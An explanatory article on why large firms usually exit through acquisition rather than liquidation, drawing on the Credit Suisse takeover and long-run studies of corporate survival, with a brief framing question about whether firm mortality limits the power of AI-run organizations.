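# Why large firms are usually acquired rather than liquidated, and what that means for power and for AI-run organizations

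## What counts as the death of a firm?

A firm exits when it stops existing as an independent business, whether because it merges with another firm, is acquired, or cannot pay its debts and has to close. In an acquisition, or takeover, one firm (the acquirer) buys control of another (the target). In a liquidation, a firm closes and its assets are sold, usually piece by piece, to pay creditors. Few exits of large companies are closures. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets from 1950 to 2009 and found that far more of them disappeared through mergers and acquisitions than through liquidation. Much of the target's assets and knowledge passes to the acquirer, so it is not obvious that an acquisition counts as a death.

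Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, ended by acquisition in 2023. After a series of scandals, clients were withdrawing their money, and in March its larger rival UBS agreed to buy it for 3 billion Swiss francs in an emergency rescue. The purchase closed on 12 June, and DW's *Switzerland* (2023) reported it as the end of a 167-year history. Yet the bank still had its branches, clients and computer systems, and about 45,000 employees had moved to UBS overnight, according to Swissinfo.

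### Five things that can end

A firm is at once a legal company, an independent management, an organization of people and routines, a stock of assets, and a set of claims that its owners hold. At Credit Suisse, these ended at different times, and some have not ended yet.

The legal company is the entity on a public register that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Credit Suisse had several, and the one at the top, the holding company Credit Suisse Group AG, merged into UBS Group AG on the day of the purchase. The main bank below it, Credit Suisse AG, lasted almost another year. UBS (2024) announced that the bank was removed from the commercial register of the Canton of Zurich on 31 May 2024 and that UBS AG took over all its rights, obligations and debts. The Swiss subsidiary merged into its UBS counterpart on 1 July 2024, according to UBS.

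Credit Suisse lost its independent management as soon as the takeover closed. UBS planned at first to run two parent banks, each with its own subsidiaries, branches and clients, but the board and executives of UBS Group took overall responsibility for both. UBS (2023) announced the closing and its nominees for the board of Credit Suisse AG in the same statement. Credit Suisse AG still had directors, but they could no longer take the bank in a direction that UBS opposed.

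The organization took much longer to disappear. Organization here means the staff together with their routines, which are repeated ways of doing things that persist even as members change, such as how a bank vets a borrower or who has to approve a large trade. Clients of Credit Suisse AG became clients of UBS AG in May 2024 but kept using Credit Suisse's platforms and tools for a time. UBS moved the last of about 1.2 million clients to its own systems only in March 2026. UBS (2026) reported more than 80,000 tests and 132,000 hours of training for frontline staff for the Swiss part of that move. The following month, chief executive Sergio Ermotti told shareholders that the integration of the business divisions and central functions was complete, as Swissinfo's *UBS CEO* reported.

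It is harder to establish how many of the people remain. The combined workforce peaked at more than 119,000 in June 2023. By May 2026, headcount had fallen by around 17,500 since the takeover, half of the 35,000 jobs UBS first planned to cut, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UBS sheds hundreds in latest job cuts after Credit Suisse deal* (2026). That figure covers staff from both banks, so it does not show how many former Credit Suisse employees are left.

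Assets (buildings, loans, software, brands, client relationships) mostly stayed in use and changed hands. An exception is Credit Suisse's old computer systems, which UBS left to be shut down in the final phase of the integration. In late October 2026, UBS still expected to finish that phase within the year, according to La Télé's *UBS signe un solide troisième trimestre et avance sur Credit Suisse* (2026).

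That leaves the owners' claims, meaning the shareholders' right to a say in the company, to its profits and to whatever remains after its debts. Credit Suisse shareholders gave up theirs for one UBS share per 22.48 of their own. Holders of the bank's AT1 bonds did worse. AT1 bonds are debt that counts toward a bank's capital and that the bank can cancel in a crisis if certain conditions are met. Their holders were lenders, but their money also depended on the bank's survival. On the day of the rescue, the Swiss financial regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. About 3,000 complainants appealed, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025). The court revoked the order in October 2025. It held that the bank had enough capital at the time, so the bond contracts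 did not allow a write-off, and that no law gave the regulator a sufficient basis either. It has not yet ruled on whether to restore the bonds. The dispute was still pending on 22 October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026), more than two years after the bank had left the register.

The legal company can also outlive the business it once ran. In 1948, the British retailer Marks & Spencer was selling everyday clothing. Seventy years later it was the same legal company, but 60% of its turnover came from food, mostly prepared food, which had hardly any market in 1948. The example comes from *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of research by Geoff Meeks and Geoffrey Whittington on the survival of British companies.

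### Three ways of counting a death

Researchers differ on which of these endings to count as a company's death. Daepp and colleagues count a company as dead in the year it stops reporting sales in Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and as born when it first reports sales there, which may be long after its founding. If a company stops reporting for some years and then returns, they add the two stretches together and treat them as one life. They acknowledge that a death in their data need not be a failure, and that acquired companies often persist in some form as parts of other organizations.

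Meeks and Whittington use independence to decide whether a company has survived. They count a company as dead when it leaves the population of larger independent British companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, most often because another company has bought it. They accept that customers and employees may feel little effect, for example when brands continue under a new owner.

Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, uses nearly the opposite rule. It defines the death of an enterprise as the dissolution of a combination of production factors (roughly, the people, equipment and premises that work together) with no other enterprise involved. It excludes closures that result solely from a merger, break-up or restructuring.

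Credit Suisse would count as dead in 2023 under the British test of independence (though Meeks and Whittington left financial firms out of their sample), but not under the Eurostat rule. A high death rate among listed companies is therefore compatible with a low rate of closure, and figures from the two kinds of study are comparable only after adjusting for the definition.

### The routes of exit

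In a merger two firms combine into one. Usually one legal company absorbs the other, though sometimes both come under a new parent. Shareholders of both firms end up with shares in the combined firm. Even when the firms present the deal as a union of equals, one board replaces two, so at least one management loses its independence. Many data sources group mergers and acquisitions together because the difference is often a matter of legal form.

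When one firm acquires another, it buys enough of the target's shares to control it. The target may then stay on the company register for decades as a subsidiary, with its own name and payroll. But it stops being independent on the day of the purchase, and its former shareholders receive cash or shares in the acquirer.

Private investors can also buy a firm, whether they are an investment fund, a wealthy family, or the firm's own managers with outside backing. When they borrow most of the price and the target has to carry the debt, the purchase is a leveraged buyout. The usual visible result is a delisting, which is the removal of a company's shares from a stock exchange for any reason. Often the firm keeps its staff, plants and name, and no other operating company absorbs it. It may even return to the stock market, as the American computer maker Dell did in 2018 after being taken private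 in 2013. Of all the routes, this one least deserves to be called a death, but in stock-market data the company disappears just as it would if it had closed.

The remaining routes usually begin when a firm cannot pay its debts. Bankruptcy is a court process for such a firm, and it can end in three ways.

In a reorganization, the court approves a plan that cuts the firm's debts, and the business goes on. Creditors often accept shares instead of repayment and become the new owners, while the old shareholders typically get little or nothing. The legal company and most of the organization usually survive, though often with fewer staff and different top managers.

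Bankruptcy can also end in a sale of the business to a buyer who takes the working parts and leaves most of the old debts behind. In 2009, a newly formed company, with the US government as its largest shareholder, bought General Motors' main plants and brands and took over its name. The old legal company became Motors Liquidation Company and remained in existence to settle with its creditors. Drivers and most dealers kept doing business with General Motors, although the original company was going to be dissolved.

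A firm is liquidated when nobody will buy or finance the business as a whole, or when it is solvent but its owners would rather have the proceeds than the business. A liquidator sells the machines, the property, the stock and perhaps the brand, often to different buyers. The firm's routines stop because the people who carried them out no longer work together. The assets survive, and sometimes they stay together. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese construction company founded in AD 578 and reputedly the oldest company in the world, went into liquidation in 2006, and a single buyer, Takamatsu Corporation, purchased its assets. Its legal form was a liquidation, but a count based on what happened to the assets might well record it as an acquisition.

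The usual results are as follows, though single cases depart from them.

| Route | Legal company | Independent management | Organization | Assets | Owners' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Often ends for one firm | Ends for at least one firm | Changes over years | Stay in use | Become shares in the combined firm |
| Acquisition by another firm | Often continues as a subsidiary | Ends | Continues in part inside the acquirer | Pass to the acquirer's control | End, for cash or shares |
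| Purchase by private investors | Continues | Continues under new owners | Continues | Stay in use | End, usually for cash |
| Bankruptcy ending in reorganization | Usually continues | Continues, often with new managers | Continues, often smaller | Mostly stay in use | Usually end, with little or no payment |
| Bankruptcy ending in sale | Ends after the sale | Ends | Passes in part to the buyer | Pass to the buyer | Usually end, with little or no payment |
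| Liquidation | Ends | Ends | Ends | Go to buyers, often separately | End, after creditors have had their share |

Normally only liquidation destroys the organization outright, but the old owners' claims end or change form in every kind of exit, even when the business carries on much as before.

### Leaving a list

Popular accounts of corporate mortality are often based on how few of the companies on an old list of the largest are still on it today. The Fortune 500, for instance, ranks American companies by revenue and has a fixed number of places. If thirty younger companies grow past the threshold in a given year, thirty others must drop off, and this would happen even if no company ever closed or changed hands. A company that falls from 490th to 510th place is still the same legal entity, with the same management and owners. It may even have grown, but more slowly than its rivals.

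Meeks and Whittington found 19 British companies that lasted from 1948 to 2018 as independent listed firms. Eight of them failed to keep pace with the growth of the economy, but they did not die in any of the five senses. Similarly, Eurostat does not count it as a death when an enterprise leaves one of its categories only because the enterprise has changed its line of business.

Companies also leave such lists when someone buys them. Turnover therefore includes both relative decline and real exits, and telling them apart requires checking what happened to each company that left.

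### The claim about power

One reassuring argument about big business is that no firm can gather power indefinitely, because large firms die and the money, knowledge and influence they have built up go with them.

People extend this argument to AI because corporations are a familiar example of something that pursues goals with more than one person's abilities. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the comparison only in a limited sense. It places corporations closest to "collective superintelligence", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups. If mortality has helped keep corporations in check, it matters whether it would do the same for AI-run organizations, in which AI systems do the managing and most of the work. Companies that develop or sell AI but are managed by people,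 such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are not AI-run in this sense.

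## How do large firms disappear?

Companies disappear from the stock market most often because another company buys them. In the North American data of Daepp and colleagues, mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of exits, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for 8.0%. British figures for 1948 to 2018 show 1,555 takeovers and 89 outright failures. Both counts include many mid-sized companies, but the very largest firms have fared worse. Hannah (1996), in *La evolución de las grandes empresas en el siglo XX*, traced the hundred largest industrial firms of 1912 and concluded that most of those that disappeared were closed, broken up or sold for very little.

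### Takeovers and failures among listed companies

Daepp and colleagues studied 26,561 companies, after excluding 2,292 that never reported any sales. They give the following causes for the companies that died between 1950 and 2009.

| Cause of exit | Share of exits |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Privatization | 2.8% |
| Leveraged buyout | 0.4% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
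| Reverse acquisition | 0.4% |
| New format | 0.4% |
| Unlisted | 15.2% |
| Other | 28.0% |

The labels "other" and "unlisted" do not show what became of a company. Excluding exits with those labels leaves 57.1% of the total. Acquisitions make up 79% of these (45.1 divided by 57.1), and bankruptcy and liquidation make up 14%. Privatizations and leveraged buyouts are also purchases, and including them would raise the share of purchases to about 85%.

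*Death on the stock exchange* (Meeks and Whittington, 2023) followed 1,513 large quoted companies in Britain from 1948, of which only 19 lasted the full seventy years. According to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School, 83% disappeared through a takeover, 89 companies failed outright and 17 stopped being quoted. Outright failure here means liquidation, receivership or administration. In the last two, an outsider takes control of a company that cannot pay its creditors.

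These numbers must include companies other than the 1948 group, because only 1,494 of that group had died by 2018, fewer than the 1,555 takeovers. The others presumably joined the population after 1948, although the summary does not define this wider group. If 1,555 is 83% of all exits, there were about 1,870 exits. The three causes in the summary cover 1,661 of them, leaving roughly 210 without a stated cause. Even if all 210 were failures, takeovers would still outnumber failures by five to one.

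At most about 315 exits in the wider count had a cause other than takeover. If that count includes all 1,494 deaths among the original companies of 1948, then more than three-quarters of those deaths were takeovers, even if all the other exits were also from this group.

In both countries, about half of the companies disappeared within ten years. Daepp and colleagues describe this with a constant hazard, meaning that a company has roughly the same risk of disappearing in every year it is listed. If λ is that yearly risk, the share of companies left after *t* years is e^(−λt), and half have gone after (ln 2)/λ years. When they included companies that survived to the end of the period, they estimated this half-life at 10.5 to 11.9 years, depending on the method. The British data fit the same curve fairly well. If half of the remaining companies disappear every ten years, one in 128 is left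 after seventy years, or about 12 of the original 1,513. The actual number was 19, partly because post-war controls on takeovers kept survival higher in the first years.

Daepp and colleagues found that the risk of acquisition also hardly changed with age. But Loderer and Waelchli (2013), in *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, found that the risks of takeover and failure both dropped significantly as listed firms aged. They had expected firms to become more vulnerable as they ran out of opportunities to grow. The disagreement is about when companies disappear, and does not affect how common takeovers are relative to failures.

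### Exits without a clear cause

"Other" and "unlisted" together make up 43.2% of the North American exits, nearly as much as mergers and acquisitions, and Daepp and colleagues do not define either term. A company can stop reporting sales for harmless reasons, such as moving to a smaller market with lighter reporting duties or, if it is foreign, giving up its American listing.

*Merger-Driven Listing Dynamics* (Eckbo and Lithell, 2023) explains that an American exchange can also delist a company "for cause", for instance because it has filed for bankruptcy or because its share price has fallen below a required minimum. A company that loses its listing over its share price may close a year or two later, after it has dropped out of the data. The two unclear categories therefore probably include some failures that nobody recorded as failures.

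Acquisition was very likely the most common type of exit, but the figure of 79% is less certain than it looks because it assumes that the unclear exits resemble the clear ones. If all the unclear exits were takeovers, acquisitions would account for 88% of the total. If all of them were failures, failures would account for 51%, slightly more than acquisitions. The two would be equal if about 86% of the unclear exits were failures. The published figures are consistent with this, but it would mean that very few of the unclear exits were companies that simply changed markets or stopped filing accounts.

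A second difficulty is that even if every exit were labelled, an acquisition could hide a failing firm. *Business Failure in UK and US Quoted Firms* (Bhattacharjee, Higson and colleagues) treats bankruptcy and acquisition as competing risks, which means that whichever comes first rules out the other. If a rival buys a company six months before it would have become insolvent, the statistics record an acquisition and the bankruptcy never happens. The bankruptcy rate can therefore be low even when many firms are in serious trouble, and the number of acquisitions alone cannot show how many of the targets were healthy.

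### The industrial giants of 1912

Hannah followed 100 companies from 1912 to 1995. They were practically all the mining and manufacturing companies in the world, excluding state enterprises, with a stock-market value of at least $26 million in 1912. About four-fifths were American, British or German. US Steel, the largest, had 221,025 employees, and the others averaged about 15,000 each.

By then, 52 of the hundred were clearly independent companies, and 21 were still among the hundred largest industrial firms in the world. At some point, 29 had gone through liquidation, dissolution or bankruptcy.

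Some of the 29 companies that went bankrupt are also among the 52 survivors. Texaco, for instance, went bankrupt in 1987, but in 1995 it was an independent oil company about five times as large as in 1912, even after adjusting for the general rise in share prices. Hannah left nationalized companies out of the 29 but suspected that state ownership had saved some of them from failing. The figure therefore overstates how many companies ended in bankruptcy and may understate how many came close.

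Hannah also measured how well each company had kept its size relative to the stock market. Hannah divided each company's 1995 value by the rise in an index of American industrial shares since 1912, then compared the result with the company's 1912 value. Stock prices had risen by about 6% a year on average, so without this adjustment nearly every survivor would have looked like a success. A ratio of 1 means the company kept pace with the market. For companies that had disappeared, Hannah used the estimated purchase price at the time, adjusted in the same way. The median ratio was 0.4, so the typical giant had lost 60% of its relative size by 1995 or by the date it disappeared, and only 35 of the hundred had grown by this measure.

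Hannah wrote that most of the companies that vanished did so in one of three ways. Some closed and were liquidated, as Central Leather was in 1952. Others, such as the sewing-machine maker Singer, were broken up. A third group, including the railway-car builder Pullman, were sold for insignificant prices that reflected their decline. In a few cases the buyer hoped for a recovery that never came. Daimler-Benz bought the German electrical company AEG in 1985 with that hope, which Hannah judged far too optimistic.

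Much of the apparent conflict with the North American and British results comes from how the outcomes are described. Hannah's appendix, which gives the fate of every company, lists an acquirer and a date for about 40 of the hundred. About seven passed to a state, including three French coal companies in 1945 and three firms based in Russia in 1917. Only a handful ended without a buyer or a government taking over. So acquisition was also the most common legal route by which the giants of 1912 ended. Hannah observed the same pattern in textiles, railway equipment and coal mining, where markets stagnated or shrank and other firms absorbed most of the companies.

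In at least 17 of these purchases, the adjusted price was about a third or less of what the company had been worth in 1912. Pullman, Baldwin Locomotive and the meatpacker Cudahy each sold for around a tenth of their 1912 value, and American Locomotive sold for a share that rounds to zero. But Hanson paid 1.6 times the 1912 value for the mining company Consolidated Goldfields in 1989, and the copper producers Utah and Nevada Consolidated sold for slightly more than they had been worth.

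A low ratio does not by itself show that a company was failing when it was sold. The ratio measures decline since 1912, whereas insolvency depends on debts and income at the time of sale. In 1995, US Steel and International Harvester (by then called Navistar) both had ratios of 0.1 but were independent and in business. A company can fall far behind the stock market over several decades and still have working factories, skilled staff and paying customers for a buyer to take over.

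Still, Hannah did not think that acquired firms had usually passed on much. Hannah treated a company as gone when only its name or a brand remained, because its capabilities had scattered or other firms had absorbed them. This happened to the meatpackers Armour and Swift, whose brands ended up as a minor part of a subsidiary of the food company Conagra. National Biscuit and Imperial Tobacco had also lost their independence, but they were easy to recognize inside their acquirers, which had made good use of them. Hannah called such cases isolated.

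That is a historian's judgment of individual cases rather than a measurement, but the historian had traced all one hundred companies, and it is the best available evidence on what happened to the very largest firms over most of a century. If the judgment is right, "acquired rather than liquidated" accurately describes the legal event but is misleading, for many of these firms, about what was left to acquire.

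### Where the missing companies went

*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) does a similar exercise for a later period. It checks which of the 388 largest American industrial companies on the first Fortune list, from 1955, were still among the 388 industrial companies on the Fortune 1000 list of 2018. Both lists rank companies by sales, and "industrial" covers manufacturing and mining.

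They found that 21% of the 1955 companies were still on the list. Another 21% belonged to companies on it, as Quaker Oats did to PepsiCo. Foreign firms, which do not qualify for the list, had acquired a further 22%. At least 43% of the 1955 companies had therefore been acquired, about twice as many as were still on the list themselves.

The other 36% include all the companies that closed without finding one of these buyers, as well as companies that became too small for the list, were bought by smaller American firms, or went private and stopped filing accounts with a government agency. Closures must therefore have made up less than 36%, and probably a good deal less, so acquisitions were again more common.

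Ma and colleagues warn, however, that counting a company as a survivor because its acquirer is on the list may overstate persistence. For example, Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide after accidents and poor performance, and National Steel was sold to U.S. Steel in bankruptcy. They don't give a number for such troubled companies, so we can't subtract them from the 21%.

Retail and wholesale trade had more turnover among its largest companies. Of the fifty largest in the mid-1950s, nine were still among the fifty largest in 2018. Macy's had acquired eight of the others, Albertsons had acquired three, and other companies in the 2018 top fifty had acquired three more. That leaves 27 unaccounted for, a larger share than among the industrial companies, but the test was stricter because it did not count purchases by foreign firms or by retailers outside the top fifty.

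The number of companies listed on the three major US stock exchanges fell by about half after 1996. From 1980 to 2020, 17,837 companies joined these exchanges and 18,919 left. Eckbo and Lithell suspected that many of the missing companies still existed inside other listed companies, while many economists took the decline as a sign that a listing had become less attractive.

To test this, Eckbo and Lithell built a second count in which each listed company is counted along with the firms it has bought. A company that has bought three private firms counts as four. If it then buys a listed company that had bought two firms, it gains three more and counts as seven. If a private investment fund later buys the whole group, all seven leave the count. Eckbo and Lithell excluded very small private targets, using a minimum size taken from the smallest 1% of listed companies in the same industry.

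The ordinary count averages 5,108 companies a year, and the adjusted count averages 10,907. The adjustment removes almost all of the decline after 1996. The acquisitions from 1980 to 2020 had a total transaction value of nearly $13 trillion, about twice the value of all the companies that joined the exchanges through an initial public offering.

This is good evidence that mergers, rather than closures, explain the shrinking number of listed American companies. It is weaker evidence about whether firms survive, because Eckbo and Lithell tracked ownership. Their adjusted count includes private firms that had never been listed, and it keeps a target for as long as its owner remains listed, even if the owner has closed the target's offices and dismissed its staff.

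### Why the counts differ

The studies cover different companies and define an exit in different ways.

| Study | Companies | Period | What counts as an exit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daepp and colleagues | 26,561 listed companies in North America | 1950–2009 | End of sales reports | 45.1% mergers and acquisitions, 8.0% bankruptcy or liquidation |
| Meeks and Whittington | Large quoted UK companies, without finance, mining or agriculture | 1948–2018 | Loss of independence or of the listing | 1,555 takeovers, 89 failures |
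| Hannah | The world's 100 largest industrial firms of 1912 | 1912–1995 | Loss of independence | 52 independent, 29 with a past liquidation, dissolution or bankruptcy |
| Ma and colleagues | The 388 largest US industrial firms of 1955 | 1955–2018 | Absence from the 2018 Fortune list | 21% on the list, 21% inside firms on it, 22% under foreign owners |
| Eckbo and Lithell | Companies on the three major US exchanges | 1980–2020 | Delisting | 18,919 delistings, but almost no decline once targets count as survivors |

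Size makes the most visible difference to how long companies survive. Slightly more than half of Hannah's giant companies were still independent after 83 years, while half of an ordinary group of listed companies had disappeared after about ten years. Some of that gap comes from Hannah's method. The companies of 1912 had already survived the wave of mergers and failures around 1900, and Hannah noted that a study starting in 1900 would have found a lower survival rate. Hannah also counted a company as a survivor if it merged and later separated again, or if it was nationalized and later privatized.

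But the other studies support the same conclusion. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they first reported sales lived longer, and most of the 19 British survivors had been large in 1948. The biggest firms are hard to buy, so they are more likely to lose their independence after they have shrunk. That would help explain why so many of Hannah's acquisitions were cheap, although Hannah did not test this.

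Most acquisitions involve much smaller companies. *Analysis of Merger & Acquisition Activity* (Huang, Yang and Zhao, 2025), a paper by economists at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, covers 447 deals from 2020 to 2024 in which one listed American company bought another. The median target had assets of about $1.2 billion and annual sales of $201 million. The median acquirer had assets of $6.8 billion, nearly six times as much. Statistics that count every exit equally therefore mainly describe companies of about the median target's size.

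The period a study covers also affects its results. Hannah's companies lived through two world wars, the Russian Revolution and several rounds of nationalization, which have little counterpart in American data after 1950. Takeovers also come in waves. Huang and colleagues found that more deals generally went through in years when the stock market did well, so a study that covers many boom years tends to record more takeovers.

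The way companies closed also changed. In *Why are corporations terminated?*, Colvin, de Jong and colleagues (2025) identified all 196 companies on the Dutch stock exchange that closed between 1903 and 1996. Before the Second World War, most closed through voluntary liquidation, in which shareholders chose to close the company and take out their money. After the war, bankruptcy forced by creditors became the norm, although Dutch bankruptcy law had not changed. Colvin and colleagues attribute the shift to Dutch business leaders coming to believe that a company serves more people than its shareholders. Their data leave out mergers, so they cannot show whether acquisition was the usual end for Dutch companies.

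Evidence from other countries is thinner. Eckbo and Lithell examined 74 countries and found that in about four-fifths of them the number of listed companies had peaked and then fallen, by nearly half on average, much as in the United States. After those peaks, however, companies outside the United States were significantly more likely to leave the stock market altogether instead of being bought by a listed company. Some went to private or foreign buyers and others failed, so we can't assume that the American pattern of one listed company absorbing another holds elsewhere.

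The hardest difference to correct for is how studies treat distressed sales. National Steel, for example, could correctly be described in three ways. Ma and colleagues counted it as surviving through its acquirer but flagged the bankruptcy. A researcher who recorded the event that removed it from the stock market might have entered a bankruptcy, and one who followed Hannah's approach would have asked how little the buyer paid. No count in the table separates sales of sound companies from sales of failing ones, so the counts can't show what share of acquisitions were rescues or bargain purchases.

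Listed companies that disappeared in North America and Britain since about 1950 were usually acquired. Takeovers outnumber recorded failures by more than five to one in the North American data and by more than seventeen to one in the British data. Only an extreme reading of the unclear exits would reverse the North American result. Acquisition was also the most common way for the giants of 1912 to lose their independence. The evidence that the acquired companies were usually in good health is much weaker.

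In Huang and colleagues' sample of recent American deals, the median target had a net income of $6 million before the deal, and the average target lost $2 million. Although these companies were not very profitable, buyers generally paid well above the market price for them, which they would have had little reason to do if most of the targets had been close to collapse.

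## Why are large firms bought more often than closed?

A large firm is usually worth more to some buyer as a working business than its parts would bring in separately, so its owners do better by selling it than by closing it. Whether a sale is possible depends on five amounts:

- V, what the target is worth in the buyer's hands
- C, the integration cost, meaning what the buyer must spend to make the target work as part of itself
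- B, what it would cost the buyer to build the same business from scratch
- S, what the target is worth if it carries on as it stands
- L, its liquidation value, meaning what its assets would bring in after the costs of closing

The buyer will pay at most V − C, and no more than B, because above that price it would be cheaper to build. The owners will accept no less than the larger of S and L. A sale is therefore possible if

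min(V − C, B) ≥ max(S, L).

Suppose the target is worth 95 to a buyer who would have to spend 10 on integration, while building the same business would cost 120. The buyer would pay at most 85. The target is worth 70 as it stands and 45 in liquidation, so the owners would accept no less than 70. Any price between 70 and 85 suits both sides, and the sale gives them a gain of 15 to divide.

If integration cost 30 instead, the ceiling would be 65 and the owners would not sell. They would not close the firm either, because they would still do better by keeping it running. Owners gain by closing only if L is larger than both S and every possible buyer's ceiling. In the example, the firm's value as it stands would have to fall from 70 to below 45, and every buyer's ceiling would have to be below 45 too. A firm can be badly run or in a shrinking market without losing that much value.

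Debt can shift the choice from shareholders to lenders. Suppose the same firm owes its lenders 100. The shareholders would receive nothing from a sale at 85, so they may prefer to hold on and hope for a recovery. The lenders would much rather have 85 than the 45 from liquidation. If they refuse further credit, the firm can't continue as it is, and the lowest price worth accepting drops to 45. A buyer without rivals might then get the firm for little more than that. Forced sales like this could help explain the very low prices that Hannah found for some of the giant firms of 1912.

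Economists have built similar comparisons into formal models. *Macroeconomic Conditions and Business Exit* (Bhattacharjee, Higson and colleagues, 2007) assumes that a growing firm can buy new equipment or acquire another firm's capital, and that it compares the prices of both and the extra costs of an acquisition. In the model, owners sell when an offer exceeds what their firm would be worth if it continued. In a stable economy, more buyers compete and prices rise, so even owners of healthy firms may sell.

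Ito (2025), in *Merger Patterns, Costly Exit, and Aggregate Implications*, adds an exit cost that firms must pay to close, which gives weak firms a strong reason to look for a merger first. The gain from a merger in Ito's model is the value of the combined firm minus the separate values of the acquirer and the target, and the two sides split it according to their bargaining power. An equal split in the example above would give a price of 77.5. Ito designed the model to fit Japanese listed companies, where nearly 30% of targets came from the least profitable tenth of firms. American targets came almost evenly from all levels of profitability. In Ito's simulations, cutting exit costs by 1% reduced the merger rate by 12.7%, but cutting them by 10% raised it by 19%.

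### What a closure costs

Closing a firm destroys its going-concern value, which is its worth as a whole, operating business. A factory's machines can be sold separately, but its order book, supplier contracts and the habits of a workforce that knows the plant are hard to sell without the factory. In the worked example, the owners would lose 25 of the 70 by closing.

A firm that waits until it cannot pay its debts also faces the cost of bankruptcy. *A Typology of U.S. Corporate Bankruptcy* (Waldock, 2019) cites several small studies, mostly of listed companies, that put this cost at 5% to 10% of the firm's assets, and a broader study that put it at up to 20%. Estimates of legal costs alone run from 1.4% to 5%. For a firm worth 70, a 10% cost would be 7, which could tip a close decision toward an early sale. But the loss of going-concern value is probably a stronger reason to sell early, unless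 the parts sell for nearly as much as the whole. Waldock also notes that bankruptcy may improve a firm's cash flow on balance, even when financial distress as a whole is expensive.

A large firm also doesn't need one buyer for everything, so it has more ways to attract buyers than a firm with a single product. Anthology, an American education-software company, filed for bankruptcy in late 2025 with $1.625 billion of debt. It sold one unit to Ellucian for about $70 million and another to Encoura for about $50 million, according to ElevenFlo, a blog about bankruptcies. The remaining business emerged free of debt as Blackboard, owned by the investment firms Oaktree and Nexus.

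### Rescues arranged by governments

A bank's liquidation value leaves out the harm its closure would do to depositors, borrowers and other banks. Owners have little reason to consider that harm, but governments do, so they sometimes pay to make a sale possible.

The sale of Credit Suisse to UBS is a recent example. The Swiss government, central bank and financial regulator arranged it over a weekend in March 2023. The central bank provided emergency loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on a set of Credit Suisse's assets after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion. This reduced UBS's risk, so it could afford to pay more. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without using it.

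Governments also help large industrial firms, though not always by finding a buyer. When the German construction group Holzmann got into severe difficulties, chancellor Gerhard Schröder led an effort in which its creditors agreed to lend it another two billion marks (Köke 2001). Köke's *Determinants of acquisition and failure* suggests that very large firms in trouble have a better chance of such help. Holzmann still filed for insolvency in 2002.

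### Too big to buy

The largest firms may find no buyer with enough money, even if they are well worth buying. Köke, drawing on earlier research, explains that bigger firms have fewer potential buyers and that buyers' own wealth limits what they can pay. The typical acquirer in the deals that Huang and colleagues studied was several times larger than the typical target, but no potential buyer is several times larger than one of the world's ten largest companies. Competition authorities may also object to a purchase by the rivals that could best afford it, although the law makes an exception for some failing firms.

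A very large firm can still merge with a company of similar size by exchanging shares, which requires little cash. It can also sell divisions one at a time, or shrink until a buyer can afford what remains.

### Estimating both risks together

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how size and other characteristics affect the chances of takeover and bankruptcy. They followed about 4,100 companies listed in the UK between 1965 and 2002. There were 1,858 acquisitions and 206 bankruptcies, defined as compulsory liquidations.

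In their competing-risks model, the yearly risk of exit by route *k*, for a company that has lasted until then, is

risk_k = baseline_k(age) × exp(β_k · x).

Here *x* stands for the company's characteristics and the state of the economy, and β_k for how strongly each affects route *k*. Takeover and bankruptcy have separate values of β, so the same characteristic can raise one risk and lower the other.

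| Change, with everything else equal | Risk of acquisition | Risk of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| More cash flow relative to assets | Higher | No clear effect |
| More short-term assets relative to short-term debts | Higher | No clear effect |
| A larger share of debt in the firm's funding | No clear effect | Higher |
| US economy one standard deviation above its trend | 23% higher | 15% lower |
| Long-term interest rates one standard deviation more volatile | 27% lower | No clear effect |

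Mid-sized companies were the most likely takeover targets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the risks of takeover and bankruptcy both drop sharply among the largest companies, and their estimates imply that bankruptcy risk drops much faster. Compared with a company of the size most likely to be taken over, one with nearly 300 times as much fixed capital has a little under half the risk of takeover but only about a ninth of the risk of bankruptcy. The ratio of takeover risk to bankruptcy risk is therefore about four times higher for the larger company. The exact figures are uncertain because few companies are that large and the model assumes a smooth curve, but they help explain why very large companies rarely close even though they are hard to buy.

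The results on cash suggest that buyers were not mainly acquiring companies close to failure. German evidence supports this less. Köke studied 1,670 medium-sized and large German firms, listed and unlisted, from 1986 to 1995. Of these, 25% were acquired and 1.9% failed. Acquired and failing firms had similar characteristics, and both groups differed from the survivors in performance, debt and size.

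The two studies differ in ways that could explain this conflict. Köke compared averages one characteristic at a time, while the British study estimated the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. Köke also counted any change of controlling owner as an acquisition, and German firms typically had one dominant shareholder. The British estimates are the better guide to what attracts a buyer to a listed company, but the method assumes that the two risks are independent after accounting for the measured characteristics. That assumption would be wrong if buyers often bought firms because they saw trouble that the accounts did not yet show.

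In a downturn, more firms need rescuing and fewer can afford to rescue them. The American business cycle predicted British takeovers and bankruptcies better than the British cycle did, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute to American demand for British companies and exports. Sharp changes in the exchange rate hit newly listed companies especially hard, raising their risk of bankruptcy and lowering their chance of takeover.

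Disagreement about price also prevents sales in bad years. *Exiting the market by mergers and acquisitions* (Cappelli and Cucculelli, 2023) describes how the gap between buyers' offers and the prices sellers would accept widened after the 2008 financial crisis. In the worked example, a recession might lower the buyer's maximum price from 85 to 65 while the owners still believe their firm is worth 70.

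Cappelli and Cucculelli compared European manufacturers that became acquisition targets with others that went bankrupt or liquidated. Before the crisis, research, patents and new products or processes all made acquisition more likely, but afterwards only patents did. A patent has clear legal boundaries, whereas a nervous buyer would find it harder to check the value of a research team. Most of the firms were small or medium-sized, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

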